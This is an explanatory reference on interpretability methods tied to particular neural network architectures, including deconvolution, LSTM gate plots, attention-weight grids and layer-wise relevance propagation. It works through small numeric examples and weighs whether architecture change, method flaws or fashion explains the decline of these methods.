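# Interpretability methods tied to one neural network architecture, and why they declined

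## Convolutional networks, LSTMs and attention: what each method read

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned from its training examples and why it gives one output rather than another. Between 2013 and 2019, much of this work examined specific parts of specific kinds of network. In image networks, researchers ran the network backwards to find which pixels had triggered a response (deconvolution), and they displayed the filters as small pictures. In LSTMs, which process text and other sequences, they plotted the gates and memory cells. In translation and classification models, they treated attention weights as reasons for a prediction.

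All four practices survive in textbooks, surveys and some applied fields, but they no longer count for much as evidence about the leading models. Over roughly the same years, the leading models changed their architecture, the fixed plan that determines which operations a network applies, in what order, and how they connect. Whether this change explains the practices' decline is harder to settle than it seems, and understanding why requires some knowledge of the networks.

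### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image goes in as the brightness of its pixels, a text as one list of numbers (a vector) for each word or word fragment. The arithmetic happens in units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result for a given input is the unit's activation. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, write a unit of a typical layer as

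$$h_j = F\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ the bias and $F$ the non-linear function. A common choice for $F$ in the 2010s was ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, a layer of two ReLU units, and one output:

- $h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 + 1) = 1$
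- $h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) = 0$
- $y = 3h_1 + 2h_2 = 3$

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. A small increase in $x_1$ changes $h_1$ by twice as much, and $y$ changes by three times as much as $h_1$, so the gradient of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is 6. The path through $h_2$ adds nothing because that unit is on the flat part of ReLU.

Training applies the same calculation to the weights. Suppose the right answer was 2. The squared error, or loss, is then 1, and its gradient with respect to the first weight (the 2 in front of $x_1$) is 6. Training therefore lowers that weight a little, say to 1.94, which brings the output to 2.82 and the loss to about 0.67. A network acquires its behaviour through many such adjustments, over millions of weights and examples. Since nobody picks the final weights, what a given unit will respond to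 isn't known in advance.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations for every input. A picture of a filter shows weights, while a plot of a gate or a memory cell shows activations.

### Convolutional networks: filters and feature maps

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs far fewer weights than one in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. If a filter has −1s in its left column and +1s in its right, the sum is large where a dark area meets a bright one on its right, and near zero where the brightness is uniform. Each filter's sums form a grid called a feature map.

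ReLU then sets the negative responses to zero. Max pooling, the usual next step, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the picture, but it also discards the exact position of each largest value, which deconvolution has to recover from a record saved during the forward pass.

AlexNet was the network that drew general notice. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described it as five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers and a final classifier, with 60 million weights and biases, trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, reported that it had an error rate of 16.4% in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, compared with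 26.1% for the runner-up. They also complained that there was no clear understanding of why such networks did so well.

The obvious way to interpret a convolutional network was to look at its filters. In the version of the network that Zeiler and Fergus built, the first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 positions, with three weights at each position for red, green and blue, so each filter can be printed as a tiny colour picture. A second-layer filter takes its input from the 96 maps of the first layer, so it may have up to 96 weights at each position, and there is no natural way to show those in colour. This is why the common practice of displaying features was, as Zeiler and Fergus observed, mostly limited to the first layer. Their deconvolution method made deeper layers viewable by projecting an activation in a feature map back to the pixels. An older approach, which they credit to Erhan and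 colleagues in 2009, was to search for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit.

### Recurrent networks: gates and cells

Text and speech are sequences of varying length. A recurrent network processes them one item at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Each new state depends on the current item and the previous state, so in principle the last state can reflect the first item.

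Simple recurrent networks were hard to train on long sequences. The gradient passes back through every step and is multiplied by a factor at each one, so over many steps it either vanishes or explodes. Multiplying by 0.9 a hundred times leaves about 0.00003 of the original gradient, while multiplying by 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, avoids much of this with memory cells. Each cell holds one number, and three gates with values between 0 and 1 control it. The forget gate sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate how much new material goes in, and the output gate how much of the cell's content enters the hidden state. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell carries its number forward unchanged. Because the update adds to the old value instead of transforming it again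 at each step, gradients can survive over many steps.

LSTM gates invited interpretation because their names described jobs (remember, forget, reveal) and they took values between 0 and 1, which a person could read as off and on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They then coloured the text by the value of individual cells and counted how often each gate was near 0 or 1. Their layers had between 64 and 512 cells, few enough for a person to inspect by eye. *LSTMVis* (2016) was an interactive tool for the same kind of inspection, and its related-work discussion cites earlier visualizations of convolutional networks as an inspiration.

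### Attention and the transformer: grids of weights

The first neural translation systems of the 2010s typically used two recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and the other produced the translation from that vector. Translation quality fell on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) kept one vector for each source word instead. For every word of the translation, the model gives each source word a non-negative attention weight, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. If three source words have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first entries of their vectors are 10, 0 and 5, the first entry of the average is 7.5. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations,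 from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

The attention weights for a whole sentence form a grid, with a row for each translated word and a column for each source word. Bahdanau and colleagues printed these grids in shades of grey in the same paper that introduced the architecture, and recommended them as an "intuitive way to inspect" which words the model had aligned. Other researchers later took the weights to be reasons for a model's decision, a stronger claim that caused a dispute in 2019. Despite their name, attention weights are activations in the sense used above, since the network computes them afresh for every input.

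At this stage attention was an addition to a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence. Its transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in a text takes weighted averages over the positions in that same text (self-attention), and then a small feed-forward network with a ReLU in the middle processes each position separately. A residual connection adds each step's input to its output. The model also needs explicit information about word order, which a recurrent network gets from processing the words in sequence.

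Much of the transformer's appeal was its training speed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a recurrent network cannot compute its tenth state before its ninth, so training time grows with the length of the text however many processors are available. A transformer can handle all positions at once during training, but its computation grows with the square of the length because it compares every position with every other. Vaswani and colleagues trained their basic model in twelve hours on eight graphics processors, and their larger one beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two BLEU points. They mentioned interpretability only as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention. The transformer also produced far more attention weights to examine. Its encoder alone has six layers with eight attention heads each, a head being one set of weighted averages, so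 a single sentence produces 48 grids of weights where the 2014 model produced one.

The transformer quickly took over language research. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one on books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. The larger version averaged 82.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 71.0 for a recurrent model with attention. This version has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so it produces 384 grids of attention weights for each input.

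Computer vision adopted transformers more slowly than language processing did. Convolutional networks still dominated vision when Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into square patches and gave the patches to a transformer as if they were words. When trained only on the standard ImageNet set, their model scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. When trained on about 300 million images, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images, and used about a quarter of the computation.

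### The two sets of dates

| Date | Model family | Reading method |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | Search for the image that most excites a unit (Erhan and colleagues) |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network | |
| November 2013 | | Deconvolution (Zeiler and Fergus) |
| September 2014 | Attention inside a recurrent translation model | Grids of attention weights (Bahdanau and colleagues) |
| June 2015 | | Plots of LSTM cells and gates (Karpathy and colleagues) |
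| June 2016 | | Interactive inspection of LSTM states (*LSTMVis*) |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Attention grids for individual heads (Vaswani and colleagues) |
| October 2018 | BERT, a transformer for language | |
| 2019 | | Dispute over attention weights as explanations |
| October 2020 | Vision transformer | |

The older families are all still in use. In 2026 transformers dominate language modelling, and many of them now replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a set of smaller ones, only a few of which run for any given input. Convolutional networks are still commonly used for images, though transformers have replaced them for some of that work. Transformers have also replaced LSTMs in language modelling, but people still train LSTMs to forecast time series. Recurrence has since returned to language modelling. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability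 research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe Mamba and RWKV as modern recurrent architectures. Mamba keeps or discards information depending on the input, much as a gate does in an LSTM.

### Why the timing does not settle the matter

People may have stopped plotting LSTM gates because language research moved on from the LSTM, and the models they cared about no longer had LSTM gates to plot. The dates fit this explanation well enough for gates, but it may not explain why other methods declined.

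They fit the other cases badly. The dispute over attention weights began in 2019, when attention was more widely used than ever. Convolutional networks still led in vision in October 2020, so the vision transformer cannot have caused any earlier decline in the standing of deconvolution or filter pictures.

Models also grew much larger as architectures changed. The largest one-layer LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained has about 1.3 million parameters (weights and biases). BERT's larger version has 340 million, and by 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues could cite language models with more than 100 billion. Barez and colleagues describe the early studies as largely manual and consider manual inspection impractical at current sizes. Model size would have been a problem for anyone colouring text by the value of one cell at a time, even if no other architecture had replaced the LSTM.

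At least three explanations for the decline remain possible. The methods may have needed a structural component that the new architectures lack. They may have been unreliable from the start, even on the networks they were designed for. Or researchers may have moved on to other topics without any good reason in the methods or the models. Chronology alone cannot separate these explanations, because sound and flawed methods both fall out of use when nobody runs the old networks any more. The informative cases are those in which the component and the method had different histories. Attention stayed in use while researchers became less confident in reading it, and gates disappeared and then returned.

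## What it means for a method to depend on an architecture

A method can depend on an architecture in at least two ways. It may need a component that other architectures lack, as plotting forget-gate activations requires a network with forget gates. Or it may run on another architecture but give results that are hard to interpret. With some improvisation, a researcher can run deconvolution's backward pass on a transformer and get an image, but it is unclear what the image shows. Any explanation of a method's decline that relies on this dependence must therefore specify which kind is involved.

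Surveys of explainable AI divide methods coarsely into model-agnostic and model-specific. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a method model-agnostic if its implementation is independent of the model it explains, and model-specific otherwise. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines a model-agnostic method as one that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, and a model-specific method as one that needs access to the model's internals or puts some constraint on the model. The taxonomy explicitly does not grade how strict these requirements are, so a method that uses the gradients of almost any neural network is in the same class as a plot of LSTM gates.

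### Procedure, meaning and convenience

The two labels below were coined for this reference. A method has *procedural dependence* on a component if nobody can run or even state the method without it. The forget-gate plot is the clearest example.

*Interpretive dependence* means that a method runs on other architectures, but its output means what people take it to mean only in certain ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) lists as an advantage of model-agnostic results that people can understand them in the same way across all models, and the results of an interpretively dependent method lack this advantage. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks, is an example. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found well over 100 plausible ways to compute it on one standard vision transformer, with visibly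 different heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog.

A method can also depend on an architecture more weakly, when the available software or the known good settings suit one kind of network. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) reports that published descriptions often cover only fully connected layers, so programmers have to extend them to everything else. One of the sample implementations handles only two-dimensional convolutions. Someone with a network of one-dimensional convolutions would find the method unavailable, though its mathematics doesn't rule out such networks.

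Convenience can also lead researchers to use a method where nobody has justified it. Of the 175 papers in the audit by Wall and colleagues, 17 cited only a code library that implements Grad-CAM for transformers but includes no argument that the method suits them. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) likewise think that easy software probably explains why researchers outside language processing so often choose LIME and SHAP, which need only inputs and outputs.

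### A rule written for ReLU, on a network without it

Deconvolution belongs to a family of methods that send a signal backwards through the network. Their main difference, according to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), lies in what they do at each ReLU. Let $x$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that arrives from above on the way back. The rules in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) then amount to passing down

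$$\text{gradient: } \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\,R \qquad \text{deconvolution: } \max(0,R) \qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\max(0,R)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{x>0}$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The two-unit network from earlier, with $h_1 = \max(0, 2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = 3h_1 + 2h_2$, shows the difference. The backward signals reaching the two ReLUs are 3 and 2. For the input (1, 2), the second unit is off, so the gradient rule blocks its signal and $x_1$ receives 6, as before. The deconvolution rule passes both signals because both are positive, so $x_1$ receives 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 and $x_2$ receives −3 − 2 = −5. This rule does not use $x$, so it gives 8 and −5 for every input.

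Deconvolution takes account of the individual image only through the saved positions of the pooling maxima, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) explains. In a network without pooling layers, the method still runs, but it shows average salient features. It no longer explains the individual image, which is what people use it for, so its dependence on pooling is interpretive.

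The deconvolution method is less closely tied to convolution itself. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists it as requiring a convolutional architecture and image inputs, but *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adapted it to networks that process nodes and links instead of pixels, changing only the function that condenses the result into scores.

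ReLU is harder to replace, and it has become less common. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU as the norm in modern architectures. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. It gives 0.84 at $x = 1$ and −0.16 at $x = -1$, so unlike ReLU, it can output negative values.

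A programmer who ports deconvolution to a network with GELUs could handle a returning signal of −1 by clipping it to zero or by passing it through the GELU, which gives −0.16. With ReLU these were the same operation, so the original method doesn't specify which to use. Guided backpropagation also tests whether $x > 0$, which treats a unit at $x = -1$ as off, although the unit outputs −0.16 and later layers use that number. Both methods can be adapted to run with GELUs, but their rules were based on the assumption that a unit is either off or on.

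Some convolutional networks and some transformers use ReLU, and others don't. EfficientNet, a convolutional network in the same 2026 evaluation, uses SiLU, while the original 2017 transformer used ReLU in its feed-forward layers. A method tied to ReLU could therefore fail on a newer convolutional network and work on an older transformer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the same problem. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer. It divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, which keeps the total constant. In the two-unit network, the whole score of 3 goes to $h_1$. The contributions to $h_1$ from $x_1$, $x_2$ and the bias were 2, −2 and 1, so $x_1$ receives 6, $x_2$ receives −6 and the bias receives 3, which add up to 3.

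*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) calls LRP incompatible with functions like GELU that output both positive and negative values, so it sends relevance only through the positive terms. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) also reports that GELU breaks the conservation of total relevance, but restores it by assigning relevance in proportion to the computed activations. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) finds that attention heads and layer normalization (which rescales each vector) break conservation too, and restores it in attention heads by treating the attention weights as constants. *MambaLRP* (2024) provides rules for Mamba, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) provides them for transformers that take both images and text.

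LRP depends on an architecture if the method is defined as a fixed list of rules, because those rules cover only certain layers. The principle of distributing a constant total of relevance can be applied to other architectures, but each new component needs a new derivation. Sometimes a rule can also be reused. The transformer rules in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* match earlier ones for LSTM gates, because a gate and an attention weight both multiply one signal by another. The same history can therefore be described as a method declining with its architecture or adapting to a new one, depending on how the method is defined.

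### Methods that need only gradients or activations

Optimizing an input until it strongly activates a chosen unit requires the gradient of that unit with respect to the input, which can be computed for any network trained in the usual way. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied this method to 38 vision transformers. They got readable images from units inside the feed-forward layers, but mostly high-frequency noise from keys, queries and values, the vectors that an attention layer uses to compute its weights and averages.

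Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the narrower layers are harder to interpret because each number in them may have to represent several unrelated concepts. In their main model, the feed-forward layer has 3,072 numbers for each image patch, while the other layers have 768. If they are right, the method's interpretive tie is to layers wide enough to represent concepts separately, so it may suit some layers of an architecture and not others. The tie was also partly one of convenience, because they relied on tuned settings such as random shifts of position and colour during the search. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) has since applied a single framework to both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

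A probing classifier requires even less of the architecture. It is a small model trained to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from another network's activations. Every neural network has activations, so probing can be applied to any architecture. But what a result means can still depend on the architecture. An LSTM can carry information forward only in its state. If a probe can't predict the subject's number from that state just before the verb, the network has either lost the information or stored it in a form that the probe can't read. A transformer might keep the information at the subject's position and retrieve it later by attention, so a probe's failure just before the verb is much weaker evidence that the information is lost.

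In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three techniques from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV, which are modern recurrent models. The first, the tuned lens, reads a provisional prediction out of an intermediate layer. The second steers the output by adding a vector to the activations, and the third extracts correct answers from models fine-tuned to give false ones under certain conditions. The techniques mostly worked, and the researchers could improve some of the results by using the recurrent state. Such methods are a useful comparison because, if they had also declined when architectures changed, a missing component couldn't be the reason.

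### What "decline" could mean

In this report, a method declines when it stops serving as evidence about current leading models, even if it survives elsewhere. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, still lists deconvolution as useful for debugging. It also lists attention maps, with the advice to validate them against regions that experts have marked. Several different events could cause a method to decline, and each needs its own measurement.

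Counting the papers that refine or test a method, and leaving out those that only apply it, measures whether researchers are still building on it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, counted this way and found 57 papers. Wall and colleagues included applications and found 175. The two searches had different scopes, so their totals are not comparable, but a method can remain in wide use after most researchers have stopped working on it.

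Researchers may also stop using a method on leading models in particular. One could track this by listing each year's leading models and recording which methods appear in published analyses of them, but this would miss any internal work that AI companies don't publish.

To show that a successor replaced a method, we have to count papers that address the same question, whichever method they use. For example, if papers with heatmaps of which pixels mattered for a classification keep appearing at a steady rate, but fewer of the heatmaps come from deconvolution, then something else has taken deconvolution's place.

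The remaining possibility is that researchers judge the method invalid. The reasons they give are better evidence of this than citation totals, and could be found by looking for papers that cite a criticism as their reason for choosing another method, or by asking researchers directly. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) combined citation statistics with a survey of researchers to gauge the influence of interpretability work on language processing. It also cites a finding that most cited papers appeared within the five years before the paper that cites them. A paper from 2013 would therefore lose citations by 2020 even if nobody had found fault with it, so a drop in citations alone doesn't show that researchers rejected a method.

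No published count has turned up that tracks the use of deconvolution, filter pictures, gate plots or attention weights individually over time. The closest data come from Calderon and Reichart, who used a language model to sort 2,009 papers on the interpretability of language systems. Within language research, the share devoted to feature attribution, here meaning methods other than LIME and SHAP that score the parts of an input by importance, fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. That category combines attention weights with gradients and several other techniques, so the share for attention weights alone is unknown. The model sorted papers by their titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that mentions attention weights only in the body. The number of feature attribution papers may also have grown while their share fell. If the literature doubled in size over the period,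 for example, their number would have risen by a third.

### What each explanation predicts

These distinctions make it possible to test the three explanations for a method's decline: dependence, flaw and fashion. Dependence means that the method needed a component that later architectures lack. Flaw means that the method had a problem that researchers found even on the original networks. Fashion means that researchers changed topic for reasons that neither dependence nor flaw explains.

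| | Dependence | Flaw | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Timing of criticism | Use falls after the architecture is displaced, whether or not anyone has criticized the method | Criticism comes first, and use falls while the architecture is still current | No fixed order; interest can fade without any criticism |
| (b) Where the architecture survived | Use continues | Use falls there too, once people know of the criticism | Use follows the popularity of the topic in each field |
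| (c) When the component returned | Use returns | Use stays low unless someone repairs the flaw | Use stays low unless the topic becomes popular again |
| (d) Equally dependent methods without the flaw | They decline as well | They last longer, or researchers adapt them | They decline along with others of the same age, and so do portable methods |

Timing is the easiest of these to check and probably the least informative. Critics tend to write about methods that many people use, so criticism will often arrive near the peak of a method's popularity, and a later decline may have another cause. Stronger evidence would be that people who stopped using the method had read the criticism and accepted it.

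A method's continued use in applied fields is also ambiguous evidence for the dependence hypothesis. If pathologists still use deconvolution on convolutional networks, the method may work there, as the hypothesis implies. But they may also not have read the criticism, or may be using whatever their software includes.

The return of a component gives a sharper test, because only the dependence hypothesis predicts that use will recover for that reason alone. Components seldom return unchanged, however, and researchers sometimes find one where no layer bears its name. Mamba has no standard attention layer, yet *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) carries out an attention-style analysis of it, including a version of attention rollout, which combines attention grids across layers. A simplified model with a single number as its state shows why this is possible. At each step the model computes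 $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the input, and $a_t$ acts as a forget gate:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

Substituting each state into the next, from an initial state of zero, gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} c_t\,(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\,b_s\,x_s$$

The coefficient of each $x_s$ sets how much position $s$ contributes to the output at $t$, as an attention weight does. Unlike attention weights in the strict sense, these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. Still, anyone testing prediction (c) has to decide beforehand whether a grid of them counts as a return of attention, gates, or both.

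Testing prediction (d) requires a method that was just as closely tied to its components but had no comparable flaw. LRP looks like a candidate, although it has had flaws of its own. Its rules are specific to particular layers, and researchers have kept rewriting them for new ones, which suggests that ties to components are not enough to end a method's use.

### Flaws that appear only in some architectures

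*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed a condition called implementation invariance, which requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. Gradients meet this condition, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not, because rearranging a network's ReLUs can change the importance LRP assigns to the inputs even when the network still computes the same function.

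In convolutional networks, a related violation came from batch normalization, a rescaling step that often follows a convolution. Researchers remedied this by merging each such step into the convolution before it and running LRP on the merged network, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes. Transformers use layer normalization instead, and the remedy doesn't address their softmax layers or their bilinear layers, which multiply two computed quantities. The paper proves that LRP's rules for bilinear layers violate the condition even in simplified settings.

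If researchers gave up LRP on transformers for this reason, the dependence and flaw hypotheses could both reasonably explain the case, because the method would have failed from a defect that mattered because the architecture changed. Interpretive dependence in general is a flaw that appears on some architectures and not others, so the two hypotheses can't be sharply separated. A workable rule is to classify a case as dependence if the method's output meant what people took it to mean on the networks it was designed for, but not on later ones. If the output was already misleading on the original networks, the case belongs under flaw, even if the architecture later disappeared as well.

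Fashion can also play a part in both cases. Adapting a method to GELU or Mamba takes someone interested enough to derive new rules. If nobody is, the method will look to outsiders as if it can't work without the old architecture, even when a few months of work might have solved the problem.

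## Deconvolution in convolutional networks

Deconvolution uses max pooling, ReLU and convolution to trace a response back to the pixels that caused it. Critics had published their main objections to the method by 2020, while convolutional networks still led in vision, and the objections concerned the networks it was designed for. Its decline therefore does not seem to be fully explained by later networks dropping these components.

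### From one activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus first run an image through the trained network in the ordinary way. At every max-pooling step they also record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value, and they call these records switches. They then pick one activation in one feature map, set all the others in that layer to zero, and send the result back down through the network. Each layer on the way applies three operations:

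1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that its switch recorded and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
2. Rectification passes the signal through a ReLU, which removes negative values.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters in transposed form. It multiplies each value by the filter's weights and adds the results to the patch that the filter had read on the way up.

The operations repeat, layer by layer, until the signal reaches the pixels.

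Suppose that part of a feature map consists of two 2×2 neighbourhoods side by side:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&0&2\\0&2&5&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;(3,\;5)$$

Max pooling keeps the 3 and the 5. The switches record "top right" for the first neighbourhood and "bottom left" for the second. If the signal (4, −1) later arrives from above, unpooling and rectification turn it into

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0&0\\0&0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

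Suppose the filter is the edge detector from the first section, with −1s in its left column and +1s in its right. The remaining 4 puts −4s in one column of the patch and +4s in the next, which look like a dark strip beside a bright one. For an image with the 3 one row lower, the same strips would appear one row lower.

Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, call "deconvolution" a misnomer, because transposing a filter restores the size of the layer below but not its values. The procedure is much closer to computing a gradient, and differs from it only at the ReLU. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) pointed out that the filtering step is identical to the gradient calculation at a convolution. Unpooling with switches also matches the gradient calculation, since a small change to a value that isn't the maximum in its pooling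 region has no effect on the output.

### What the pictures were used for

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations in a set of validation images, projected each one back to pixels separately, and showed the results next to the matching image patches. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges with particular colours, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh or printed text. The fourth layer had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had maps for whole objects in varying poses. The nine patches for one fifth-layer map seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to grass in the background.

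The best-known practical result concerned AlexNet, whose first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The projections from its second layer also showed aliasing, which occurs when a system samples a pattern too sparsely. AlexNet's first layer moved its filters across the image in steps of four pixels (a stride of 4). At that spacing, stripes that repeat every five pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every twenty.

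Zeiler and Fergus therefore cut the stride from 4 to 2 and the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7, and the artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures. Their copy of AlexNet had left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 18.1% of the validation images, compared with 16.5% for the redesigned network. The improvement can't all be attributed to deconvolution, because the new network also had denser connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, and the gap in the first layer's coverage was visible from the filters themselves.

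Still, researchers used the pictures to find and fix a fault in the network, which measurably improved its performance. Any criticism of deconvolution has to account for this success.

### Three rules for ReLU, and a network without pooling

The previous section gave the rules that the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation apply at a ReLU. Three units are enough to show all the differences:

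| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from above | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient passes down | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolution passes down | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The gradient blocks the second unit because it was inactive in the forward pass. Deconvolution does not depend on whether a unit was active, and it blocks the first unit because the signal passed back to it is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, so it passes back only the third unit's signal.

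Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because deconvolution did not work on a network they had built. Deconvolution needs max-pooling layers, and they had replaced all of these with convolutions of stride 2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best of these networks had an error rate of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a network of about the same size that kept its pooling layers. Max-pooling had turned out to be optional in convolutional networks only a year after deconvolution was introduced as an interpretability method.

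In Springenberg and colleagues' ImageNet network, deconvolution without switches gave readable pictures for the first three layers but no recognizable structure for higher ones. They explain that a unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, so the filters alone are enough to reconstruct it. A higher unit responds to many patterns, so reconstructing one of them requires information from a particular image. To compare the methods directly, they added 2×2 max pooling to the network after training and recorded switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them, whereas deconvolution, they write, "fails completely in the absence of switches". Since adding pooling after training might have disadvantaged deconvolution, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

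Max pooling is therefore the clearest requirement. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) likewise describes the positions of the maxima as crucial. The method also requires ReLU, because the rectifying step has no agreed meaning without it.

Convolution is a looser requirement. It makes the final picture legible, but the procedure can also pass through fully connected layers. Truong and colleagues apply the method only to convolutional layers because it relies on transposed filters. A fully connected layer also has a weight matrix that can be transposed, though, and Springenberg and colleagues ran deconvolution from such a layer.

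Guided backpropagation removed the need for switches, so the loss of pooling was no longer a problem. But both guided backpropagation and deconvolution were later criticized for other reasons.

### Good pictures from untrained networks

An explanation of why a network chose "cat" over "dog" should change if one asks about "dog" instead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) credits Mahendran and Vedaldi with showing in 2016 that, for some methods of this family, the choice of neuron makes little difference to the picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel confirmed the problem in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They tested VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the two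 resulting pictures. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed substantially, but the other two stayed almost the same even though the classification had changed.

To explain this, Nie and colleagues analysed an untrained network that has a convolutional layer with ReLUs, a fully connected output layer, and random weights centred on zero. They proved that if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained. The gradient and deconvolution both return random noise.

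A toy case shows why. Take an image patch of two pixels with values (1, 1), and eight filters that point evenly in all directions: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). Each filter exists in two copies, one connected to the class score with a weight of +1 and the other with −1, which is roughly how random weights would balance out. On the forward pass, only (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a positive response to this patch. On the way back:

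- The gradient adds up the active filters from both sets of copies. They come to (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and cancel.
- Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights. What remains is (2, 2), a brighter version of the patch.
- Deconvolution also drops those copies but keeps the inactive filters. All eight filters add up to (0, 0).

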